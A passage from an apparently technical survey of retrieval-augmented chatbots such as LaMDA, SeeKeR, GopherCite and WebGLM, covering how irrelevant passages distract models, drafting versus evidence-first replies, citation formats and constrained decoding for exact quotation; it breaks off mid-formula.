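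The summaries were the shortest texts and did about as well as the full pages. Snippets twice as long did far worse because they often left out the answer. For three of the four models, length and wording mattered little as long as the text contained the answer. This is a problem for a system like LaMDA, which reads snippets and cannot open the page, although Google's snippets are probably better than those Ross and colleagues made with BM25. Good selection is also slow. A large model had to read all five pages to write the summaries, which took most of a minute per question.

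In the same study, Qwen was right 87.6% of the time when it received only the page with the answer, about six points more often than with all five pages. Five copies of the right page gave 87.7%, so the drop must have come from the content of the other four pages rather than the extra length. Mistral Nemo was the only one of the four models that lost accuracy with five copies, falling from 84.8% to 80.8%. With five different pages, it fell to 73.9%.

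### What irrelevant passages do to an answer

Some irrelevant passages do much more harm than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models a question and one passage without the answer, and told them to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't help. They defined the distracting effect of a passage p on a question q as

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

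A passage scores 1 if it always leads the model to answer and 0 if it never does. Each passage was then placed beside one that did contain the answer. Adding a passage that scored below 0.2 lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 81.1% to 80.1%, while adding one that scored above 0.8 lowered it to 75.2%. Across seven models, the strongly distracting passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. In one example, a passage stated that people wrongly believe the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A small model gave that film as its answer, even though the other passage named the correct one.

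Better retrieval makes this problem worse in one respect. Amiraz and colleagues found that the highest-ranked irrelevant passages were the most distracting, and that adding a second, more careful ranking step made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that a good retriever ranks highly resembles an answer closely enough to mislead the model. WebGLM's tuning should reduce the number of irrelevant paragraphs, but those that remain may be more distracting.

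A passage can also be true and closely related to the question but apply to the wrong year, place or person, like the paragraph about the Australian Open. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 959 multiple-choice questions and six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. One kind of question asked for a state's minimum wage on a certain date, and the misleading passage gave the correct wage for another date. When a model had answered a question correctly with no passage, adding such a misleading passage made it switch to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. This fell to 0.9% when the model was also given the right passage. False passages caused more switches, 75.4% of the time alone and 21.0% alongside the right passage.

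These results help in comparing systems that read sources together with those that read them one by one. GopherCite's model reads each page alone, so nothing contradicts a page about the wrong year until the reward model compares the candidate answers. SeeKeR and WebGLM give their models five texts at once, which should protect them if one of the five is right. However, the misleading passages in the test stated their year or place. When WebGLM cuts a paragraph from the middle of a page, it may lose the heading that gave its year or place, and then the model cannot detect the mismatch.

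Researchers disagree about whether text unrelated to the question does harm. Amiraz and colleagues cite earlier work in which random passages did none. *URAG* (2026) reports that adding ten random documents to ten retrieved ones sharply reduced accuracy on two of three tasks and had little effect on the third, where the model already did well without help. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found a small version of the effect inside the models. Inserting the sentence "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which would cut the odds of that word to about a third if the other scores stayed the same. They traced part of the effect to about ten attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Blocking those heads from reading the unrelated text recovered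 57% of the lost accuracy on average.

Designers can also limit the damage by showing the model less text at a time. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, split the retrieved text into chunks and had the model try to answer from each in turn, much as GopherCite goes through its pages. This was as accurate as giving the model all the text at once, and it used fewer tokens. But when the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the model often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

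Another remedy is to train on distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 questions with the most distracting passages they could find. On other questions from the same collection, it scored 49.4%, compared with 46.9% for a model trained on ordinary search results. The gain came entirely from questions for which no passage contained the answer, where accuracy rose from 21.0% to 32.0%. Where a passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 59.8%. The model had become better at ignoring bad passages and answering from memory, which is of limited use to a system such as GopherCite or WebGLM that must show users where its answers came from.

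## Writing the reply: draft first or evidence first

LaMDA first writes a reply from memory, then looks for evidence to check its claims and rewrites the reply. SeeKeR copies out a knowledge sentence before it writes anything to the user, and GopherCite and WebGLM also read their evidence before writing. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) calls LaMDA's order post-generation attribution and the other order post-retrieval attribution.

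### LaMDA: rewriting a draft

LaMDA learned to revise through two fine-tuning tasks. In the table, "context" means the conversation so far.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a query | Context and draft ("He is 31 years old right now") | A query for the toolset ("Rafael Nadal's age") |
| Revising | Context, draft, query and result ("Rafael Nadal / Age / 35") | A reply to the user ("He is 35 years old right now") or another query |

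The training examples came from crowdworkers who corrected LaMDA's side of a conversation. Some chatted with LaMDA, and others went through records of earlier conversations turn by turn. For each statement, the worker decided whether it needed a source. Common-sense statements didn't need one, and neither did claims about the character LaMDA was playing, such as "I baked three cakes last week". If a claim did need a source, the worker searched for it, rewrote the statement to include well-sourced claims and added the address of any web page used. The workers produced the 40,000 corrected turns in LaMDA's training data. The 9,000 labeled turns were used to teach the model to rank its own queries and revisions.

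The instruction to include well-sourced claims allows a worker to replace a false claim instead of correcting it. LaMDA also replaces a false claim in the Gascoigne example. Its draft contains the false claim that Rosalie Gascoigne inspired Miró, along with praise for her sculptures and a stated preference for her later work. The first snippet it finds, from an Australian gallery's website, describes her life as an inspiration to people who find their calling late. The second mentions that she practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. In the final reply, LaMDA calls her life inspiring, asks whether the user knew about the flower arrangement and gives the gallery's address.

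The user never saw the draft, so LaMDA had nothing to retract, and the new fact has a source. But neither snippet mentions Miró. LaMDA dropped the claim because it found no evidence for it, and it might also have dropped a true claim that the two short snippets didn't cover. It also dropped its opinion of her later work, which needed no source. The user had asked about the sculptures, but the reply was mostly about the sculptor's life.

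Thoppilan and colleagues chose this order because they had already trained LaMDA to give safe, sensible and interesting replies. By revising a finished draft, they could improve its grounding without losing those gains. Komeili and colleagues instead include the search results in the input from which their model writes its reply.

Revision can leave errors in place or introduce new ones. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly told a user that there was no evidence Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, but three questions later it said he had brought back rock samples from there. In another, it added two large numbers correctly, but when the user put a subtraction into a story about giving away apples, it answered 164,292 instead of 166,253. When the user reworded the question slightly, LaMDA answered "6" and cited a web page. Its calculator could have done the subtraction, but only if the model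 had first turned the story into "184624-18371".

### How much of the draft survives

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested LaMDA's revision step separately by giving it finished passages to revise. They used 150 answers to factual questions and 150 passages of step-by-step reasoning, all written by Google's PaLM model, and 150 replies that LaMDA had written in conversations. Raters judged what share of the sentences the retrieved evidence fully supported, before and after revision, and whether the revision completely kept the original intent. The researchers also tested their own system, RARR, which they had designed to change as little as possible.

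| Passages | LaMDA: sentences supported | LaMDA: intent kept | RARR: sentences supported | RARR: intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's factual answers | 18.3% to 30.4% | 26.0% | 35.4% to 43.4% | 90.0% |
| PaLM's reasoning | 15.8% to 27.0% | 40.0% | 24.5% to 31.5% | 92.6% |
| LaMDA's replies | 16.0% to 27.1% | 21.3% | 13.2% to 28.3% | 95.6% |

The starting figures differ because each system retrieved its own evidence. LaMDA's revisions raised support by 11 or 12 points, but usually changed what the passage was about. One passage named the chairman of an Indian pay commission and misdated its report to 2016. RARR corrected the year to 2015 and changed nothing else. LaMDA replaced the error with a different fact, as in the Gascoigne example, this time with a remark beginning "I heard" about the commission's proposal to raise minimum pay.

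Gao and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair, because Google had not trained LaMDA to preserve a text. LaMDA is also designed to take a conversation as input, so they put the line "Tell me something interesting" before each of PaLM's passages, which may have led it to add new facts. That line can't be the whole explanation, though, because LaMDA kept the intent least often when revising its own replies, which came with real conversations. Replacing one fact with another may be fine in a chat, but not when a user has asked for a particular fact, such as a date.

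RARR has the opposite weakness and can leave false claims in place. It writes questions about the passage, searches the web for each one and edits only where the evidence disagrees with the passage, rejecting large edits. In a passage about Homer Simpson, it changed the number of fingers on his hand from five to four but left the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. It also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, including false ones. Dropping the claim, as LaMDA tends to do, is safer in such cases.

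Writing a draft first can also bias the search. When the researchers searched for a sentence from a draft, "California actually produces the most peaches", they found an article that repeated the claim. When they searched for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article stating that South Carolina had overtaken California. LaMDA's published queries are neutral in this sense. For example, "Miró and Gascoigne" names two artists without asserting that one influenced the other.

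### Knowledge-to-response

SeeKeR's order of work comes from *Reason first, then respond* by Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021), who argued that a model has too much to do if it must read documents and write a conversational reply in one step. Earlier systems that did both at once sometimes combined parts of several documents into a false statement, or ignored the documents and gave a generic reply. In their method, knowledge-to-response, a knowledge model reads the conversation and writes down the relevant fact, and a response model then writes a reply from the conversation and that fact.

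Expert raters judged 100 replies from each system in conversations about Wikipedia topics. They found hallucinations in 7% of the two-step, knowledge-to-response replies, compared with 16% for a model that read Wikipedia passages and replied in one step. But they rated only 53% of the two-step replies as engaging, compared with 66% of the one-step replies. Both kinds of reply were about equally knowledgeable.

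Another advantage is that developers can replace one half of the system without retraining the other. Adolphs and colleagues used a question-answering model that gives very short answers as the knowledge model. Asked when the Dallas Cowboys last won a playoff game, it output "2014", and the response model turned this into a full sentence. On Natural Questions, however, the response model left out the short answer, right or wrong, in about a quarter of its replies. The short answers were correct 46.7% of the time, but only 39.0% of the finished replies contained the correct answer. When the researchers had the response model generate more candidate replies and chose the first that included the short answer, the share with the correct answer rose to 46.3%.

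The response model will also repeat a false statement if it is given one. In a conversation about huskies, the researchers replaced the knowledge with an invented claim that companies like Starbucks use the dogs to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. The model replied that huskies "are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks". It had always received correct knowledge in training, so nothing there taught it to reject false claims.

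The researchers therefore trained another version in which the knowledge was sometimes wrong. Each example included a number from 0 to 10 showing how likely the knowledge was to be right, so a 7 meant it was right about 70% of the time. Developers could set this number when using the model. Raising it from 0 to 10 increased the word overlap between the knowledge and the reply from 37.9 to 66.8 out of 100. The setting controls how much the model relies on the knowledge, but someone still has to judge how reliable the knowledge is.

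### SeeKeR's two writing steps

SeeKeR adds a web search to this design. Its knowledge module reads the conversation and the five retrieved documents, then outputs one or more relevant phrases or sentences. Shuster and colleagues describe this as essentially a copying task, where the hard part is choosing what to copy. The model learned to copy from examples, and the generation settings in the paper don't force its output to match a document. They do require at least ten tokens, and they block any three-token sequence already used in the conversation or in an earlier knowledge sentence, which stops SeeKeR from repeating a fact in the same words.

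The response module then receives the conversation with the knowledge sentence added between special markers. It doesn't receive the documents, so it can't recover anything the knowledge module left out or check what the sentence meant on its original page.

To train the two modules, the researchers needed examples that paired a source sentence with a reply based on it. Two collections already had them, because the crowdworkers who wrote the replies had marked the sentences they used. These were Wizard of the Internet, with 22,487 suitable examples, and the older Wizard of Wikipedia, with 77,310. The researchers converted other datasets to the same form. The largest that they used for both modules of the dialogue model was MS MARCO, a collection of questions, web passages and answers written by people. The answers had to make sense when read aloud by a smart speaker, so they often didn't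 match any sentence in the passages. For each answer, the researchers found the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the sentence)

Suppose the answer is "Rafael Nadal first won the French Open in 2005" and a passage contains the sentence "Nadal won his first French Open in 2005". The answer has nine words, the sentence has eight, and they share seven, so F1 is 14/17, or about 0.82. The researchers kept an example if the highest-scoring sentence had an F1 of at least 0.5. They then trained the knowledge module to generate that sentence from the question and passages, and the response module to generate the human answer from the question and that sentence.

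Only 281,658 of the 808,731 examples, about 35%, passed this test. The filter removes answers that have no basis in the passages, but it also removes some good ones. If the answer is "He was nineteen years old" and the passage gives Nadal's date of birth and the date of his win, the two may share no words. SeeKeR therefore trained more on restating a single sentence than on combining facts or calculating from them.

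The researchers used three question-answering collections to train only the knowledge module, because the answers were too short to serve as replies. Everyday conversation often involves no outside fact, so for three collections of it they used a name or thing that appeared in both the conversation and the reply as the "knowledge".

### One model or several

SeeKeR uses one model for queries, knowledge and replies. The researchers also built a dialogue version with separate BART models for queries and knowledge. BART is an older language model with about 400 million parameters, so this version had nearly 800 million more parameters. People who chatted with both versions rated the one with separate models lower on most measures.

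| Share of replies rated | One shared model | Separate BART models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 78.5% | 55.4% |
| Knowledgeable | 46.5% | 41.9% |
| Engaging | 90.4% | 75.1% |
| Factually incorrect | 3.9% | 4.0% |

This doesn't prove that sharing is better, because the shared model had 2.7 billion parameters at every step, and the researchers suspect that BART was too small for its tasks. They didn't have enough memory to test three full-size models.

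The text-continuation version allowed a cleaner comparison, because the researchers could train three copies of GPT-2, one for each step, and compare them with a single copy of the same size that did all three steps. With search results, the largest version had a perplexity of 10.4 with three models and 11.3 with one. With an ideal document, the figures were 8.4 and 8.5. The researchers call the advantage of three models marginal, though it is bigger with search results, which a real system has to use. Adolphs and colleagues had found a similarly small difference. In their system, sharing one model lowered the overlap between replies and the correct knowledge from 29.2 to 27.3. Since three models need three times the memory, sharing one seems reasonable.

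Sharing one model between tasks can make its replies worse. When Shuster and colleagues trained one model for both dialogue and text continuation, the share of engaging dialogue replies fell from 90.4% to 84.4%, and the share of consistent ones from 78.5% to 70.9%. Factual errors fell slightly, from 3.9% to 2.9%. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) kept the shared design, using one language model for every step except the search itself.

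### Where evidence-first replies go wrong

SeeKeR did well against other chatbots, but some of its conversations show the drawbacks of building every reply around a retrieved fact. In one, it recited facts about the basketball player Tacko Fall instead of conversing. In others, it kept talking about chess or the salary cap of the Pittsburgh Penguins ice hockey team after the other person had lost interest. The response module receives the whole conversation, so it could in principle detect the loss of interest, but it also receives a new fact on the old subject and has learned to use the facts it is given.

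Shuster and colleagues suggested letting the model decide when to use knowledge. *BlenderBot 3* does this by first deciding, from the last turn of the conversation, whether to search. This makes its pipeline less fixed than SeeKeR's, but the remaining steps run in the same order.

The Terry Teachout error is more serious, because separating knowledge from reply was meant to prevent this kind of mix-up. The error came from a retrieved page that mentioned both a book by Teachout and one by Michelle Alexander, and SeeKeR credited him with hers. The separation doesn't help if the knowledge module copies the wrong part of a page, or if a copied phrase loses the name that went with it. GPT-3, a much larger model with no search, avoided the error. Given the same opening about recent developments, it correctly described Teachout as a theatre critic and author, though it gave no recent news.

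When such an error occurs, developers can read SeeKeR's query, documents and knowledge sentence to find the step that caused it. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), people chatting with a search-based system reported whether a failure came from the query, the search results or the final reply. Training on these reports improved the system more than training on feedback about the final reply alone.

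### Which order works better

No experiment has compared LaMDA and SeeKeR directly, and Google never released LaMDA. The nearest evidence is *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods that cite sources while writing with methods that draft first and add or check citations afterwards. Nearly all of the methods used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison covers citations but not the rewriting of claims, so it is only partly relevant to LaMDA.

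The results depended on the task. On ALCE, a set of open questions, the best-developed method of citing afterwards included 75% of the correct sources, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. It also scored higher on citation correctness, which combines missing and wrong citations, with 42% against 21%. On FEVER, a set of single claims to verify, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness and citing afterwards scored 75%, but citing while writing included only 27% of the correct sources, compared with 74% for citing afterwards. On a set of scientific texts, the two were almost equal. The methods also differed in more than when they added citations, and Saxena and colleagues found that adding retrieval improved citations more than any other change.

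Drafting first is still in use, and *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a growing group of systems that write a draft, check each claim against sources and then repair or delete unsupported claims. Checking claim by claim addresses a weakness of LaMDA's revision, in which one unsupported sentence about Miró led to a new reply. The usual objection is that a second pass takes extra work. *C²-Cite* (2026) raises this objection to adding citations afterwards. For a simple question, though, LaMDA and SeeKeR need the same number of steps. LaMDA writes a draft, a query and a revision, while SeeKeR writes a query, a knowledge sentence and a reply.

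## Quoting and citing sources

The four systems differ widely in how much they help a reader check a reply. SeeKeR gives no help, since it doesn't display its knowledge sentence. A reader who doubts the reply has to start a new search.

LaMDA cites sources by adding web addresses, as crowdworkers did in its training examples. Thoppilan and colleagues let them put the address at the end of the message or link it to particular words. The calculator and the ready-made database entries supply no address, so the reply about Nadal's age would come without one. Of LaMDA's replies that make explicit claims about the world, 65% give the addresses of their sources. This measure, called citation accuracy, excludes well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs. As defined, it doesn't test whether the page supports the reply. An address also leads to a whole page, so to check that Rosalie Gascoigne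 practised flower arrangement, a reader must open the gallery's website and find the sentence.

Readers can check a WebGLM answer by following its reference numbers to the paragraphs it cites, while GopherCite gives them a verbatim quote of only a few words to check. Menick and colleagues chose short quotes partly to help their raters, who can judge a quote faster than a web page.

Citing sources within the text, as WebGLM does, became the common style. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* reviewed 134 papers, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and found that 62% used in-text citations, while only 13% aimed to quote their sources. Most cited a whole document or a paragraph, and 12% cited single sentences.

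### Claim, title and quote in one string

GopherCite's model writes a claim and its evidence as one string, a format that Menick and colleagues call inline evidence. The string gives the claim in angle brackets, then the title of the source page in round brackets, then the quote in square brackets, with percent signs to distinguish these brackets from ordinary ones. In one example, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quote is a sentence listing the cartoon's characters, including the talking Great Dane. Because the quote is just more text to generate, GopherCite can use an ordinary language model, without the specialised components that other systems use to mark where a quotation starts and ends in a document.

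The order of the parts determines how the model arrives at them. If c is the web text in the model's input, then

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) · P(evidence | answer, question, c)

Suppose the model gives the answer "2005" a probability of 0.6 and, after writing that answer, gives a certain quote a probability of 0.5. The probability of both together is 0.3. The mathematics would work equally well with the quote first, but putting the answer first lets developers calculate how probable an answer is without considering its evidence. They can also supply a claim and have the model continue with a quote for it.

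The disadvantage is that the model commits to a claim before it looks for a quote. It has already read the page, so the claim may well come from there, but it may also come from the model's parameters. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quote shows why the model gave its answer.

### How constrained decoding keeps a quote exact

A language model can easily change a word when it copies a long passage. GopherCite prevents this with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would make the quote differ from the source. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general method. Before the model chooses its next token, a program checks every token in the vocabulary against a set of rules and sets the probability of those that fail to zero. GopherCite's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. In practice, the program changes the model's raw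 scores, called logits, before they become probabilities:

l′(v) = l(v) if token v is allowed, and −∞ if it is not

A score of −∞ becomes a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the allowed tokens grow in proportion so that they add up to one. The method requires no change to the model.

The rules must apply to the quote but not to the wording of the claim, so GopherCite's program tracks which part of the string the model is writing. The program has seven states and moves to the next when the model writes one of the bracket marks. The table shows the states for the question "When did Nadal first win the French Open?"

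| State | Tokens allowed | Example of the text written |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Any | – |
| Within the claim | Any | "In 2005" |
| Claim ended | Only the mark that opens a title | – |
| Within the title | Only those that spell out the title of a page in the model's input | "Rafael Nadal" |
| Title ended | Only the mark that opens a quote | – |
| Within the quote | Those that begin a quote, continue it exactly as in the source, or end it | "won his first French Open in 2005" |
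| Quote ended | Any, including the mark that opens another claim | – |

Suppose the page contains only two sentences: "Nadal won his first French Open in 2005. He won his first Australian Open in 2009." For simplicity, assume every word is one token. The quote can begin with any word on the page. After "won his first", the model can continue with "French" or "Australian", or end the quote. Suppose that without this restriction the model would give "French" a probability of 60%, "Wimbledon" 20%, "Australian" 16% and the closing mark 4%. The program removes "Wimbledon" and rescales the rest to 75%, 20% and 5%. After "French Open in", the only word that can follow is "2005".

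The model therefore can't misquote the date, but it wrote its claim without constraints, so the claim could be "In 2006" even though the quote gives 2005. There is also a one-in-five chance that it picks "Australian" and produces an exact quote about the wrong tournament. Quotes may also leave words out. Some of the handwritten examples that Menick and colleagues gave the model join separate parts of a page with dots, and their rules let the model start a new quote while it is already inside one. Each part would be exact, but a careless omission can change the overall meaning.

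The program was a prototype that lacked some features. In a later training stage, Menick and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the model's reward when the string was malformed, the claim or quote was empty, the quote was very short, or the title or quote didn't match the source. The comparison with the source ignored capitalization.

### Teaching GopherCite to quote

No good collection of answers in this format existed when the project began. Natural Questions contains short answers and supporting paragraphs that a program could have put into the template, but models trained on such examples did poorly and produced output that lacked variety. Paying people to write examples, as the developers of LaMDA and WebGPT had done, was expensive. Menick and colleagues instead had Gopher, the pretrained model that GopherCite is built on, write its own training examples.

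The GopherCite researchers put a few worked examples in front of each new question and had Gopher imitate them. For Natural Questions, they drew the examples from five they had written by hand. Gopher learned from them to pick reasonable evidence but often failed to copy it exactly, especially when the quote was long, so the researchers turned on constrained decoding. Answers to the ELI5 questions are longer and less likely to repeat the words of a page. For these questions, Gopher wrote only the claim, and a program then picked the most similar parts of the page as evidence. GopherCite relied on text matching too, though only for training data.

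This produced tens of thousands of answers, which paid raters then judged. To qualify, a rater's choice between two answers had to agree with the researchers' own choice at least 85% of the time on a set of test items. For each answer, raters responded to two questions:

- "Is the answer a plausible reply to the question?" An answer fails if it is off-topic or incoherent, or if it isn't clear that it makes sense as a reply.
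- "Is the answer supported by the accompanying evidence?" An answer fails if the rater needs any further information to be convinced of the whole of it, or knows that it is false.

A reply is "plausible" here if it is the kind of answer the question calls for, whether or not it is true. For example, "He is 31" is a plausible reply to a question about Nadal's age even if he is not 31. When answering the second question, raters could also use the page's title, which helps when a quote refers to its subject only as "he" or "the city".

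Menick and colleagues kept only answers that passed both tests and fine-tuned Gopher on 5,151 of them. They stopped after 60 training steps of 128 examples each, when the model stopped improving at predicting answers it hadn't seen. They kept the training short to preserve Gopher's general abilities and the variety of its output. Variety matters because GopherCite chooses among many candidate answers. Even without constraints, about 75% of the quotes the fine-tuned model produced for new questions were verbatim.

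An exact quote can still be poor evidence. Menick and colleagues tested this on 121 ELI5 questions, using Gopher before any fine-tuning. When Gopher chose its own quotes under constrained decoding, raters found only 20.7% of its answers supported and plausible. When a program instead picked the sentences that shared the most text with Gopher's answer, the figure was 42.1%. Both methods show the reader exact source text, so the difference must come from the choice of passage or from the answers themselves. The comparison somewhat favours the program, which could use longer passages and pick from eight answers. Fine-tuning raised the figure for the model's own quotes to 36.4% when the system returned its first answer, a large improvement but no better than text matching had achieved without fine-tuning.

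### How WebGLM learned to cite

Liu and colleagues also had a language model write WebGLM's training data, but they used a larger model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-3. They took the questions from ELI5 and tried several ways of getting GPT-3 to cite well. WebGLM's retriever also learned from these cited answers.

Instructions alone didn't get GPT-3 to cite references reliably. When told to mark the references it used, it sometimes gave each number its own brackets and sometimes put several numbers in one pair. When the format was specified, it cited useless paragraphs, even after being told not to. Adding a worked example solved the problem. The example included some useless paragraphs that its answer didn't cite, which showed that GPT-3 could ignore some of its input. One example usually gave better answers than several, because each example needs its own paragraphs, which take up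 much of the input. With an example in place, the instruction could be short: "Read the references provided and answer the corresponding question." GPT-3 wrote about 83,000 answers this way.

Some of the reference numbers were wrong, and others referred to paragraphs that didn't exist. The text next to a wrong number was often correct, so Liu and colleagues could repair the references by matching words. Models still make this kind of citation mistake. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model can corrupt a publication's details even while it is processing database search results.

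Their program splits an answer into segments at the reference numbers and compares each segment with all the paragraphs for that question. The new references for segment s_i are

∇_i = { r in R : f(s_i, r) ≥ T }

Each segment of an answer cites every paragraph in the set R whose score f reaches a threshold T, so it can have several references or none. The score is Rouge-1, a measure of word overlap that was also used to train the retriever. Liu and colleagues tested different values of T on answers they had checked by hand, and 0.57 worked best.

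In the earlier example, "Nadal won his first French Open in 2005", the repair removes any reference to the paragraph about his birthplace. But it cites the paragraph about his first Australian Open as well as the one about the right tournament, because both score above the 0.57 threshold. The repair can also remove a correct reference, because a segment that restates a fact in entirely new words may score too low.

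Liu and colleagues describe the score as precision in one part of their paper and as F1 in another. Unlike precision, F1 falls as the segment leaves out more of the paragraph. If a segment of 20 words comes entirely from a paragraph of 80 words, its precision is 1, but its F1 is 2 × 20 / (20 + 80) = 0.4, which is below the threshold. Precision is therefore better for comparing short segments with long paragraphs.

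After the repair, the researchers discarded answers that shared few words with any of the paragraphs, since GPT-3 had probably written these from memory. They also discarded answers that had few references or too many wrong citation numbers originally. The remaining answers, about 45,000, form WebGLM-QA, the dataset used to train WebGLM's answer-writing model.

### What the repair and filtering achieved

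To test the filter, Liu and colleagues had people rate 210 examples from the data, some unfiltered and some filtered with one of two overlap measures. They then trained a small 2-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and had people rate its answers. Citation accuracy is scored from 0 to 3. Objectivity, scored from 0 to 1, measures whether all the information in an answer comes from the references.

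| Filter | Training answers: citation accuracy | Training answers: objectivity | Trained model: citation accuracy | Trained model: objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.370 | 0.805 | 2.655 | 0.961 |
| Rouge-L | 2.573 | 0.841 | 2.727 | 0.952 |
| Rouge-1 (used for WebGLM) | 2.688 | 0.890 | 2.743 | 0.976 |

Filtering improved the data much more than it improved the trained model. Citation accuracy rose by 0.32 in the data but by only 0.09 in the model, whose correctness score was 2.738 with or without the Rouge-1 filter. A model apparently learns most of what it needs to know about citing from 83,000 noisy answers. The filter improved the model's fluency most, from 2.610 to 2.852, although it doesn't test for fluency.

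WebGLM's 10-billion-parameter model cited sources more accurately than GPT-3, which had generated its training data. With the same retrieved paragraphs and no reranking, WebGLM's model scored 2.723 for citation accuracy and 0.961 for objectivity, while GPT-3 scored 2.607 and 0.927. Their correctness scores were almost equal, at 2.757 and 2.752. GPT-3 had no worked example in this test, which put it at a disadvantage. In another test, GPT-3 had examples and both models used the references that WebGPT had collected. WebGLM's model still scored higher than GPT-3 for citation accuracy, at 2.808 against 2.726, while WebGPT's own answers scored 2.837. A smaller model can outperform the model that generated its training data here because it is trained only on the answers that were kept, after a program has corrected their references.

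Liu and colleagues describe the repair as a way to prepare training data, not to check the answers users receive. When WebGLM answers a question, its model writes the reference numbers itself, and they can be wrong.

### Exact quotation after GopherCite

An exact quote proves that its words appear in the source, and a high overlap score suggests that a sentence came from a particular paragraph, but someone still has to read the text and judge whether it supports the claim. Research from 2026 shows that an exact quote can be far from good evidence.

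*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow the exact wording of a manual. Its method is close to GopherCite's. The model writes freely until it opens a square bracket, and from then on it can only copy a continuous stretch of the source or close the bracket. Without this constraint, Mistral Nemo often invented the text inside the brackets. On one set of medical questions, only 37.1% of its quotes were verbatim, and the constraint raised this to 99.2%. The remaining errors seem to occur when the opening bracket and the first letter of the quote form a single token, so the program doesn't detect that a quote has begun.

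Averaged over four sets of questions, the constraint raised the share of Mistral Nemo's quotes that were verbatim from 63.9% to 98.5%. But it did not make the model better at choosing what to quote. The overlap between its quotes and the correct answers was 0.475 without the constraint and 0.473 with it. The constraint also roughly doubled the average time per answer.

Allowing a model to generate only tokens that continue the source text also doesn't ensure that a quote ends in the right place. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and computer code, along with random strings of characters. On average, the models reproduced 51.9% of the passages perfectly without this constraint and 51.6% with it. In one case, a model left out the second sentence of a laboratory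 procedure because the first ended with a company's address in brackets, which looked like a natural place to stop. A quote that ends too early can lose a condition or an exception. Larger models have trouble too, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced only 56.0% of the contract passages correctly.

Zhang and colleagues found that errors cluster where the model is nearly undecided. They measure this by the margin

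Δ = (score of the next source token) − (highest score of any other token)

A large positive margin means the model is confident about continuing to copy. When the margin is near zero, the model may change a word or run past the end of the passage. The method adds a small learned correction that raises the margin in the middle of a passage and lowers it at the end. This increased the share of perfect copies from 51.9% to 70.3% and made the models about 15 times as fast, because they could copy many tokens in one step. Fine-tuning alone achieved 91.3%, and combining it with the correction achieved 95.2%. GopherCite's developers had likewise combined fine-tuning with a constraint.

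*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) directly compared constrained decoding with repair by word overlap. The models had to follow each claim with a document's label and a verbatim quote from that document. In the first version, the models were only instructed to do this. In the second, a program much like GopherCite's enforced the format and the exact wording. In the third, the model wrote its quote freely, and a program replaced any inexact quote with the most similar passage in the document if their Jaccard similarity was at least 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

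This repair corrects the text and keeps the document's label, whereas WebGLM's changes only the reference number. Suppose a model misquotes the page about Nadal as "won his first French Open in 2009". The misquote and the correct passage, which ends in "2005", share six of their eight distinct words, so their similarity is 0.75. But the passage "won his first Australian Open in 2009" also scores 0.75, so the repair can produce an exact quote without identifying which passage the model meant.

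The table shows results for ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well a model's citations matched the correct documents and passages in them.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: documents | Qwen3-8B: passages | Gemma-3-12B: documents | Gemma-3-12B: passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 33.9 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 | 55.1 | 39.4 | 30.0 |
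| Repair by word overlap | 81.0 | 61.9 | 53.2 | 41.8 |

Repair did better than constrained decoding in every comparison, perhaps because it lets the model finish its sentence before correcting it. On biomedical questions, though, both methods lowered Gemma's passage score from 28.8 to about 21. On ASQA, the system declined to answer about 40% of the time with either method, because its output still didn't fit the required format after up to three retries.

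In nearly every test, the models were better at finding the right document than the right passage. They also tended to cite the documents that came first. With five documents in the input, 81.8% of the citations in the biomedical test went to the first two. This bias could affect WebGLM, which gives its model five paragraphs at once. GopherCite avoids it when answering users, because each candidate answer comes from a single page.

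### Rewarding support instead of copying

Since a copied sentence nearly always counts as supported, a developer who rewards a model for supported sentences may end up with a model that only copies. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express the reward as

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

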